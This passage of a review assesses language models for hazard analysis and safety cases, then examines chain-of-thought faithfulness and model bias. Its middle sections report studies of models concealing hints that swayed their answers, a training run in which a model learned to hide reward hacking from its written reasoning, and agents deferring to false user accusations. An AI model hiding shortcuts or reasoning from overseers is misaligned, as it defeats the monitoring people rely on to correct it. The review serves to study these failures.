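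Other studies are more favourable, particularly where people structured the work. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They judged it inadequate without human intervention but thought that, with careful design, it might outperform human experts. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software that divides the analysis into automated steps and tracks the links between them. They report high accuracy on real STPA models. Tracking the links in software addresses the loss of continuity that Kaya and colleagues observed.

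The percentages from these studies should not be combined into one accuracy figure. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had an analyst question a model about possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex cases. Siddique reports that 64 percent of the responses contained useful information, though such responses can still be partly wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) applied a stricter standard and found only 19 to 37 percent of scenarios valid. The gap reflects the different standards and methods as well as the models.

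### Machinery safety

ISO 13849 gives factory machines a rating similar to the ASIL, called the required performance level. Engineers judge whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether a person could avoid the harm. A chart converts the eight possible combinations into a level from a (lowest) to e (highest). The choices are coarser than in ISO 26262, but the judgement about avoiding harm is similar to controllability.

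Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, used ChatGPT to identify hazards and assess risks for a motorized gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press. Functional safety experts reviewed the drafts, ChatGPT revised them based on the feedback, and Iyenghar compared the results with established analyses of the same machines. The revised results agreed completely with the established analyses in all four cases. ChatGPT also generated some scenarios that the established analyses lacked. Average ratings were 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for time efficiency.

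The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioner. The result raises the same concern, because if an expert keeps correcting a draft until it is right, the final version will be right however poor the first one was. Complete agreement therefore reflects the combined work of the expert and ChatGPT. Measuring ChatGPT's contribution would require counting the errors in the first drafts and comparing the final versions with what the same expert produced alone in the same time.

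The study is still useful to a company deciding how to work, because no responsible company would use a model's first draft without review. It supports the claim that competent experts can bring a model's draft up to standard for four fairly familiar machines. It does not show whether they would notice everything missing from a draft for an unfamiliar machine, with no established analysis to compare it against.

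### Safety cases

A safety case is even harder to score than a hazard list, because its value depends on whether its argument holds. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed the evidence that language models can help and found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, four to translate parts of it into formal logic, and six to look for defeaters, which are facts or doubts that would undermine the argument. Some works proposed more than one use.

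Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the idea worked. Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of the eight showed that it did, because of how the studies measured success.

Four works quizzed the model. One asked 13 knowledge questions and six that called for small examples. The questions covered the notation that engineers use to draw safety arguments, such as how many kinds of element a diagram can contain and whether one element can have several children. The answers are in manuals available online, so a model could have memorized them. The questions also test the wrong ability, because a model can know the notation without being able to tell whether a system is safe.

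Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one, the model looked for defeaters of 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors judged whether each answer matched a published defeater completely, partly or not at all. The model completely identified more than half of the published defeaters.

Graydon and Lehman give several reasons why this does not show competence. The published examples were older than the models' training data, so the models may have been repeating text they had seen. The examples were also small, came from academic papers, and omitted much of what aviation standards require of a real project. Even a perfect match would show only that the model can reproduce an argument of uncertain quality. A mismatch is ambiguous too, because a defeater missing from the published list may be either wrong or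 a real discovery. Some researchers criticized a model for producing the wrong number of defeaters, although nobody knows the right number.

The remaining studies compared several models or prompts with one another. They can show which is best, but they usually score it against the same sort of published example, so even the best may be inadequate.

The review also covers what models should be compared with. If a model helps by supplying familiar patterns of argument and common defeaters, a printed checklist might give an engineer much of the same help at lower cost and without invented content. Advocates usually point out that people make mistakes, which doesn't address this alternative. A fair trial would give one group of engineers a model, another a checklist and a third neither, and have independent experts look for flaws in the finished safety cases. Graydon and Lehman call for experiments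 on how people perform when they supervise a model.

Their slides include an example of a fluent answer that was badly wrong. A Google search about safety cases for PES, which presumably stood for "programmable electronic systems", returned an AI-written summary that expanded PES as personal protective equipment. The summary described the parts of a safety case reasonably well but then discussed masks and gloves.

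Later research has begun to study quality, but the gap remains. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using models to review safety cases automatically. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) notes that existing work focuses on producing fragments of safety cases and does not systematically evaluate their quality. The paper trains a smaller language model, BERT, on experts' judgements of defeaters so that it can classify new ones. This could save reviewers time, but the classifier learns to imitate those experts on similar material, and its outputs are not evidence that a complete safety case is sound.

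### Tasks that models do better and worse

Models are most useful where a wrong suggestion does little harm. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams tested ChatGPT 3.5 on six consumer products with a history of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. They asked it to list ways each product could fail, fill in an FMEA table, suggest ways to reduce the risks, and write guidance for designers, users and regulators. Product safety professionals then rated the results.

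ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at the other tasks, where the professionals found errors and inconsistencies. They also considered the guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. Several other models showed a similar pattern. ChatGPT 3.5 is very old by current standards, but the cause of the difference between tasks remains with newer models. An engineer can delete 12 useless suggestions from a list of 20 possible failures and keep the other eight. If a model gets 12 of 20 hazard ratings wrong, the engineer has to find out which 12, and that takes about as much work as rating all 20.

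In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a small change in one score can alter a failure's ranking. Engineers often score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. A failure with scores of 8, 3 and 5 gets 120. If a model scores difficulty of detection as 3 instead of 5, the result falls to 72 and the failure may drop well down the list, even though each score looks reasonable.

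The models do better at risk rating when the facts in the prompt nearly determine the answer. Severity depends heavily on speed and on who is hit. SAFARI supplies both, which is also why simple rules scored 0.444 for severity. Controllability depends on how the road, the weather, the vehicle and the driver's reaction time interact, so no single input determines it.

The evidence supports using a model to suggest additional hazards and causes that the team may have overlooked, and to write first drafts of descriptions that an engineer will correct. It does not support using one to set the final controllability class or to assess whether a safety argument is convincing.

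### How far omissions can be measured

Siddique defines the quality of an analysis as a fraction:

Q = number of safety-critical issues identified / number of safety-critical issues that exist

The hazards a model finds are easy to count, but no complete list of hazards exists to compare them with, so the studies above use a substitute total that they can count.

Tests usually compare a model's list of hazards with one made by experts. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes such a test by Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. A structured workflow identified hazards better than a plain request to a model, but its list was less complete than the one that experts produced alone. Such comparisons are useful, and a company could run them on its own past projects. But a model's score would not fall if it missed the same hazards as the experts, and a hazard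 that only the model found could count as an error unless someone investigated it.

Another approach is to narrow the question to a single document, which people can read to check whether the answer covers everything relevant. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) presents a method that queries a model several times and merges the answers, along with a structured dataset for STPA. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the probability of an omission falls exponentially as the number of queries grows. For example, if each query has a 30 percent chance of missing a particular item, the probability that four independent queries all miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent.

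That calculation depends heavily on the queries being independent. Asking again will help if a model misses an item by chance, but if it does not recognise the item as dangerous, it will probably miss it all four times. The chance of an omission then stays near 30 percent, or whatever share of items the model fails to recognise. Repeated queries also will not recover a hazard that the document never mentions.

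Analysts can also estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists do when they count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, a second team finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5 percent. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is 50/0.625, or 80. Together the teams listed 65, so about 15 are still missing.

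The estimate is usually too low, because some hazards are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. It is lower still if the second team has read the first team's list. If the second team still finds 50 hazards but 38 of them are now on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 53 and the estimated number missing to about one, even though the real hazards are the same and the two teams have found 13 fewer of them. The same happens when an engineer reads a model's hazard list before writing their own, or when the two lists come from models with similar training data.

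## Why a model's explanation is weak evidence for its answer

No complete list of hazards exists to check a new analysis against, so an engineer may judge a model's answer by the explanation that comes with it. Judging an answer this way works reasonably well with a human colleague. A reviewer can challenge Becker and colleagues' assumptions about braking a runaway car and repeat the steps from the three classes to the ASIL. Becker and colleagues also changed their judgement with the facts, rating controllability differently for front-wheel and rear-wheel drive.

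A model's explanation can look just like this, but it doesn't show whether the model would have given a different rating if the stated facts had been different.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some keep this "thinking" text separate from the answer the user sees. Researchers test whether the text is faithful by planting a hint in the question, removing a step from the reasoning, or trying to predict the answer from the network's internal state before the reasoning begins.

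### Planted hints

To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers can ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an early use of this test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

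Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an earlier answer and a leaked answer key. When models switched their answers after seeing a hint, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

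The models disclosed hints based on an earlier answer least often, at 35.5 percent, followed by hints based on a professor's opinion, at 53.9 percent. Engineers often give similar hints, for example by writing "we think this is C2, do you agree?" or pasting in the ratings from the previous project. A model that follows the suggestion and then justifies the rating by citing braking distance will seem to have confirmed it independently.

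### How much the figure depends on the measure

The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends on what counts as acknowledging it. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was the professor's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that the choice of method shifted rates by as much as 30 points. A shift that large could reorder many of the models, but it could not explain the whole 50-point gap between the highest and lowest.

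The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. In the companion paper, Young searched for hint-related keywords separately in the thinking and in the visible answer:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored best in the original test, but in 92.5 percent of its cases the keywords appeared in the thinking and not in the answer. An engineer whose software shows only the answer would rarely learn about the hint.

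Keyword searches have their own errors. They found mentions of the professor in about 98 percent of cases, far above the 53.9 percent in the original test. One likely reason is that a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion changed its answer. Some of the other keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", could also appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint.

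### Removing a step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that changed it *necessity*. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that were enough to produce the original answer *sufficiency*. Their overall score is:

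necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A high score means that most steps matter and no single step is enough. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, deleting a step changed its answer only 0.1 percent of the time. The figure was below 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on 486 medical questions.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared accuracy with and without written steps, and sorted the results into three groups:

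| Their term | Example | Accuracy gain from written steps | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Nemotron-Ultra, school mathematics | 43 points | 89% |
| Scaffolding | Kimi-K2.5, school mathematics | 94 points | 1% |
| Decoration | Claude Opus 4.6, film reviews | −5 points | 15% |

Low necessity can also come from redundancy, so the paper's conclusion that users can trust a "scaffolding" model's answers but not its explanations goes too far. An engineer with two independent reasons for a C3 rating would keep the rating after losing one of them. Similarly, a model may be able to make up for a removed step using the question and the remaining steps.

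Some of the high scores are doubtful too. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with a necessity of 74 to 88 percent on five of six tasks. But on film reviews, a single sentence led it to its original verdict only 1.6 percent of the time, while guessing "positive" or "negative" at random would match that verdict about half the time. Perhaps o4-mini often gave no usable answer to the edited text, and the test counted this as a change. DeepSeek-R1's results don't have this anomaly, and deleting a step changed more than 90 percent of its answers in mathematics.

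Asking a model for better explanations may not produce them. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, while necessity rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent. This was a small test on film reviews, but it suggests that a "justification" column in an FMEA template could fill with text that has little effect on the scores beside it.

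A model's answer can be wrong even when its reasoning steps affect it. Nemotron-Ultra solved only 43 percent of the mathematics problems. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured faithfulness differently. They found that unfaithful reasoning was more common when a model was uncertain, but was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was correct.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

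Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its internal state at the last token before its reasoning starts. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, averaged the internal states that preceded "yes" answers, and subtracted the average for "no" answers to get a direction in each model's internal space. Their detector, called a probe, measured how closely the model's state on a new question pointed in that direction.

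Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Most scores were above 0.9. Scores were between 0.988 and 1.000 for questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism. In those cases, the models had largely settled on an answer before writing any reasoning.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal state toward the opposite answer while it wrote. This flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one example, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the model gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow.

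A model already inclined toward C2 might similarly invent a dry road or a second pedal sensor. An engineer can catch an invented fact, but correcting it may not change the rating if the fact didn't influence the rating in the first place. However, the researchers created their false answers artificially, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters. In a reasoning model they also tested, the same kind of intervention rarely changed the answer.

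### Google's training run

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

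In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run would become 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would think the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

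Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The same could happen when an engineering company trains a model on its own hazard analyses. Reviewers would mark down an explanation like "I assumed the same rating as last year". If training penalizes such sentences, the model may learn to leave them out and still copy last year's rating.

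### What interpretability methods can reveal about one output

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by examining the network directly. Probes can already flag individual outputs. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured in the commit-abstain circuit could serve as a similar warning that a model is about to answer a question it should decline.

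Such a warning is only statistical. Suppose 50 of 1,000 risk ratings are wrong, and a probe flags 90 percent of the wrong ratings and 10 percent of the right ones. It flags 45 wrong ratings and 95 right ones, so a flagged rating has only a 32 percent chance of being wrong.

Researchers also need labelled examples to build a probe. A company with many trusted ratings could train a probe to recognise ratings that are too low, but would have to check that it also worked on new kinds of malfunction. A probe for overlooked hazards would be much harder to build, because it would need a large collection of hazards that models are known to have missed.

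Other methods try to identify which concepts influenced an answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran each question with and without written reasoning, removed the features that were active both times, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

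Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability much more than removing random ones. But a large overlap between the two runs barely predicted a large effect, and the size of the effect depended on which layer the researchers examined. Some concepts that influenced the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

If a model gave a rating of C2, a method like this might show that a feature related to braking raised the probability of that rating. This would be better evidence than a sentence about braking in the model's explanation, because the researcher would have tested the feature's effect. But it would not show whether the model gave braking the right weight or whether it should also have considered the wet road.

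These methods also require access to the network's internal state, which suppliers of commercial models generally do not give customers. Wang and colleagues worked with five open models of at most 9 billion parameters. An engineer who uses a commercial model can still change one fact in the question, such as which wheels the motor drives, and see whether the rating changes. Answers vary by chance, so this test requires asking each version several times.

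### When an explanation can be checked on its merits

Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. To solve a longer problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. Cox and colleagues found that written reasoning raised one model's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4 to 89.6 percent, and that the probes did worst on that task, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. These results fit Hashim's account and suggest that the models often worked out the answer while writing.

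This defence is weaker for risk ratings than for long calculations, because a model can rate controllability without writing out any steps, and in SAFARI written reasoning made those ratings worse.

A model's explanation could also become weaker evidence as models change. In September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports concerns that this would make reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable.

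A stronger defence is that an argument can be sound whatever produced it. Suppose a model calculates how long unwanted motor torque can last before a car gains 1.5 metres per second:

- **Force at the wheels:** 200 newton-metres of motor torque × a gear ratio of 9 ÷ a wheel radius of 0.3 metres = 6,000 newtons
- **Acceleration:** 6,000 newtons ÷ 2,000 kilograms = 3 metres per second squared
- **Time:** 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 seconds

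The engineer can look up the gear ratio, redo the arithmetic and see that a lighter car would leave less time. These checks work even if the model recalled "half a second" from a similar example and wrote the steps afterwards. But the engineer still has to consider what the calculation leaves out. On a 5 percent downhill slope, for example, gravity adds about 0.5 metres per second squared to the car's acceleration, and the time falls to 0.43 seconds.

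Premises that a model takes from a document need checking against the original. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what the models had learned in training. The models reported the conflicting claims less faithfully, and some summaries stated the opposite of the document without warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened this gap in faithfulness for Llama-3.1-70B from 26.1 to 40.7 percentage points. Such reversals were most common for subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, so they may be less common with engineering documents, but a model could still misreport a surprising test result.

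Judgements of likelihood are much harder to check this way. A model might justify C2 by writing that the driver has room to brake and that the car responds predictably. It could justify C3 just as fluently by writing that a startled driver may react late and that the road is wet. All four statements could be true. The rating depends on how much weight each one deserves, and neither explanation contains a step that the engineer can repeat to check that weighting.

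An engineer who accepts the rating is therefore trusting the model's judgement, so the model's track record matters more than the quality of its explanation. Measurements can sometimes make that trust unnecessary, but Becker and colleagues found no public measurements for controllability.

An explanation is weakest as evidence that a model missed nothing. In a HAZOP study with 19 functions and seven guidewords, an engineer can check that the model wrote an entry for all 133 combinations. That check does not show that the entries marked "no hazard" are correct or that the system has only 19 functions. If the model misses a hazard, the engineer has no assumption to challenge or step to repeat, so someone has to examine the system itself to find it.

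## Systematic bias in what models propose

An engineer who distrusts a model's answer can ask the same question several times and compare the results. Averaging the answers partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't reduce errors that go in the same direction every time.

Suppose a fault in a motor controller becomes dangerous after 300 milliseconds, and an engineer asks two models for this limit. Model A is right on average, but its answers scatter widely. Model B's answers cluster tightly around 400. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an average of n answers is:

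√(lean² + scatter²/n)

| Milliseconds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0 | 100 |
| Scatter (standard deviation) | 100 | 20 |
| Typical error of one answer | 100 | 102 |
| Typical error of the average of 25 answers | 20 | 100 |

A single answer from either model is about equally inaccurate. Averaging 25 answers makes model A useful, but model B's average is still 100 milliseconds too long. A car designed to that figure would let the fault continue well after it became dangerous. Model B also looks more trustworthy because its answers agree so closely.

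Systematic bias also does more harm than random error across a whole analysis. Each hazard keeps its worst rating from any driving situation, so random errors across dozens of situations tend to raise the final rating and lead to more protection. But if a model rates the car one controllability class too easy to control in every situation, the worst rating falls, and uncontrolled propulsion drops from ASIL D to ASIL C.

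### Safeguards that depend on people

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (*Safety Science*, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence of systematic bias in models' engineering proposals. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. The models wrote HAZOP worksheets without human help, and the researchers compared these with one prepared by experts.

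All four models scored above 86 percent (F1) for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were semantically valid. A scenario can share nearly all its words with an expert's and still be wrong, as when a model writes "high pressure because the outlet valve is open" instead of "closed". Gemini produced the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate of any model, 37 percent, only about 13 of those would be valid.

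The safeguards were also "heavily biased toward procedural measures", such as instructions, checks and training. Engineers generally prefer other measures where feasible. UC Davis' *The Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five kinds from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Procedures are administrative controls, which rank fourth. They need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors", according to UT Austin's *Hierarchy of Controls*.

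If a tank could overflow with flammable liquid, its designers could remove the hazard by using a supply vessel too small to overfill it, add a barrier such as a level switch that closes the feed valve, or tell an operator to check the level every hour. If the level rises dangerously once a year and the switch fails one time in 100, the tank would overflow about once a century with only the switch. If the operator misses the rise one time in 10, it would overflow about once a decade with only the hourly check. A second instruction to the same operator would add less protection than it seems to, because whatever caused the operator to miss the first check could also affect the second.

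The 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, shows how relying on operators for safety can fail. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), safety there depended on operators acting correctly and in time, but their procedures were inadequate and their control board did not give them accurate information.

The ranking has exceptions. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which covers the Large Hadron Collider, sets out a similar order but warns against applying it strictly to every hazard, because different measures act at different points on the way to an accident. Experts reviewing a finished plant will also propose more procedures than those reviewing one that is still being designed. The skew matters most for the new plant, because improving its design is still cheap.

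Nobody has established why the models favoured procedures. One plausible reason is that a model can suggest "train operators to monitor pressure" for almost any plant, whereas specifying a relief valve requires knowledge of the particular plant.

### What the training text over-represents

Published engineering text covers common systems and familiar failures far better than rare ones. Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *ARGOS* (2026) that models therefore rely on frequent associations and miss unusual combinations, including those that lead to some of the worst accidents.

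They tested this on 48 household-robot scenarios. Their method looks up the physical properties of each person, object and task in a rule base written by experts, then prompts a model to describe how those properties could interact. For a robot carrying hot soup near a playing child, a model might flag a collision. When given the properties, the model identified that an emergency stop to prevent the collision could spill the soup on the child. Human and automated graders preferred the hazards found by this method to those found with either a plain prompt or one asking for step-by-step physical reasoning. This is good evidence that ordinary prompts miss rare hazards, but weaker evidence that the training text is the cause.

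Country is another likely source of bias. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, without naming a country. In 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50 percent of responses, compared with the 26 percent expected if the models had reflected the countries where people speak those languages. Often the model gave the correct local answer and added the US one, but in 6.5 percent of responses the US answer replaced the local one. The bias toward US answers was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions.

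The training text has a similar skew. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found that American English was favoured in all six pretraining collections and 21 later training datasets they audited. Neither study examined engineering standards, but it is reasonable to infer that a German engineer who asks for the minimum clearance around an electrical cabinet could get a US figure. Naming the country, standard and edition in the prompt is an easy precaution.

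### People whom the analysis leaves out

A model that assumes a typical healthy adult would miss hazards to other people. For example, a gap in a machine guard may keep out an adult's hand but admit a child's, and an alarm that only makes a sound does not warn a deaf worker.

The evidence that models make this assumption comes from general assistants. *DisaBench* (2026) describes a model that told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants for wearable devices and found that a child's voice did not reliably lead to more careful answers. When requests could harm the speaker, the assistants gave unsafe responses to each of the two child voices 80.6 percent of the time, at least as often as to adult voices.

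In SAFARI, the models identified nearly everyone at risk, but when a model correctly repeats "pedestrian" from the prompt, its analysis may still depend on that person being able to jump out of the way. Chen and colleagues' rule base addresses this by attaching properties such as unpredictable movement to the word "child". An engineer can do something similar by listing the groups of people to consider and asking the model about each one.

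### How wording changes the answer

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this with four risk scenarios in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In one, a storm threatens 600 pieces of municipal equipment. The safe option saves 200 for certain, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. The same safe option can also be described by saying that 400 "are lost".

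All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Letting the models read more about each option usually narrowed the gap but rarely brought it reliably below 10 points. Most of the added information also counted against the gamble, so some of the narrowing may not mean that the wording affected the models less.

These were older models that answered directly. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were not sensitive to such wording. Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not fully remove the effect. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including the reasoning model GPT-5, 240 decisions in health care, finance, careers and law. They changed only whether the prompt gave the chance of success or of not succeeding.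 The recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of cases overall and in 33.4 percent for GPT-5. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63 percent of cases flipped between yes and no.

In a smaller test on three of the models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7 percent of the time, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34 percent of the time. Someone who only repeated the question would have thought the advice was fairly stable. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the disagreement between opposite wordings to 6.7 percent, about the same as when the wording was simply repeated.

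Describing outcomes as losses made the advice in this study more cautious, but it made the models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study more willing to gamble. An engineer therefore can't rely on this wording to make a model cautious.

The kind of answer an engineer requests can matter even more. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When asked for an academic assessment, the models pointed out specific problems with the evidence in 92 to 100 percent of responses. When asked for management advice, they did so in 7 to 18 percent. Most of the cautious management answers came from one scenario that ended with the open question "How should we judge this?" When the request was for a recommendation or supporting arguments, only 1 of 200 responses was suitably cautious.

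The models could still identify the problem. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships, 73 to 100 percent of their responses were cautious. A safety engineer might see the same pattern after asking a model to "write the case for longer inspection intervals" based on a fall in valve failures. It would be better to ask first what the failure data can support.

### Agreement and false reassurance

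*FramingQA* (2026) separates framing, where a model reasons from an assumption built into the question, from agreement-seeking, or sycophancy, where it gives way to the user's opinion. Young's tests showed that models can follow a hint about a professor's opinion without acknowledging it. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions from the user lowered performance on probability exercises for every model configuration tested. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that AI agents damaged work they had already done correctly when users falsely accused them of mistakes.

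The evidence closest to a safety review comes from software security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models inspect pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed. They supplied notes from an automated analysis tool with the code and falsified some of them. A false note that a missing check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with a true note about the same operation. A false note that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

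This asymmetry is a safety concern in hazard analysis because old worksheets contain many entries like "relief valve adequate". If models treat these entries as they treated the software notes, they will accept the reassurances and question the warnings.

Information unrelated to the code also affected the models' verdicts. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, showed eight models identical code with reassuring or alarming context. Their average measure of how far the verdicts moved was 33.2 percent for the wording of the task, 23.5 percent for an earlier verdict and 18.4 percent for the author's status, such as principal security engineer or junior developer. Alarming context led models to flag more real vulnerabilities but also more safe code, so they did not get better at telling the two apart. Some models moved in the opposite direction from the rest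 in response to an author's status or an earlier verdict.

Slanted prompts are probably common. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers at work and classed almost half of their actions as biased. The share was higher when the developers were using a model.

### Which biases engineering studies have measured

| Suspected bias | Where researchers measured it | Status for safety engineering |
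|---|---|---|
| Procedures over physical safeguards | HAZOP worksheets from one plant diagram | Measured |
| Common hazards over rare ones | Household-robot hazard scenarios | Partly measured; cause unproven |
| Trust in false reassurances | Software security reviews | Measured for software, inferred for physical systems |
| Influence of an author's status or an earlier verdict | Software security reviews | Measured for software, inferred for physical systems |
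| Gain or loss wording | General risk choices and personal advice | Inferred |
| Less caution when asked for a recommendation | Business advice | Inferred |
| US practice as the default | General facts about laws, dates and measurements | Inferred |
| Neglect of children and disabled people | General assistants | Inferred |

A bias inferred from other fields may be weaker in engineering because prompts contain more technical detail, or stronger where the right answer is less certain. A company can test for it with its own model and tasks at modest cost.

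### How to test a model for bias

The simplest test is to change one detail that should not matter. An engineer could have a model rate 100 hazards twice, once with a note that a senior engineer drafted the description and once with a note that a trainee did. Suppose 30 ratings differ. If the differences are random, about 15 should be lower in the "senior engineer" version. If 25 are lower, the note is almost certainly influencing the ratings, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 times in 10,000.

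The changed detail must be irrelevant to the rating. Changing "adult" to "child" may justify a different rating, so that change tests whether the model responds to a relevant difference.

A second test reverses the framing. The engineer asks the model why a relief valve is adequate, then why it is inadequate, and finally asks neutrally whether it is adequate. Every case needs both the positive and negative framing. Chandramouli and Gernand originally framed the disease outbreak only as a gain and the storm only as a loss, so a difference could have come from the subject rather than the framing. To rule this out, they added a version of each scenario with the opposite framing.

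*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends varying the user's stated position and measuring agreement separately from correctness. Otherwise, a model that agrees with everything would look competent whenever the user is right. The test set should therefore include both correct and incorrect user suggestions about the same valve.

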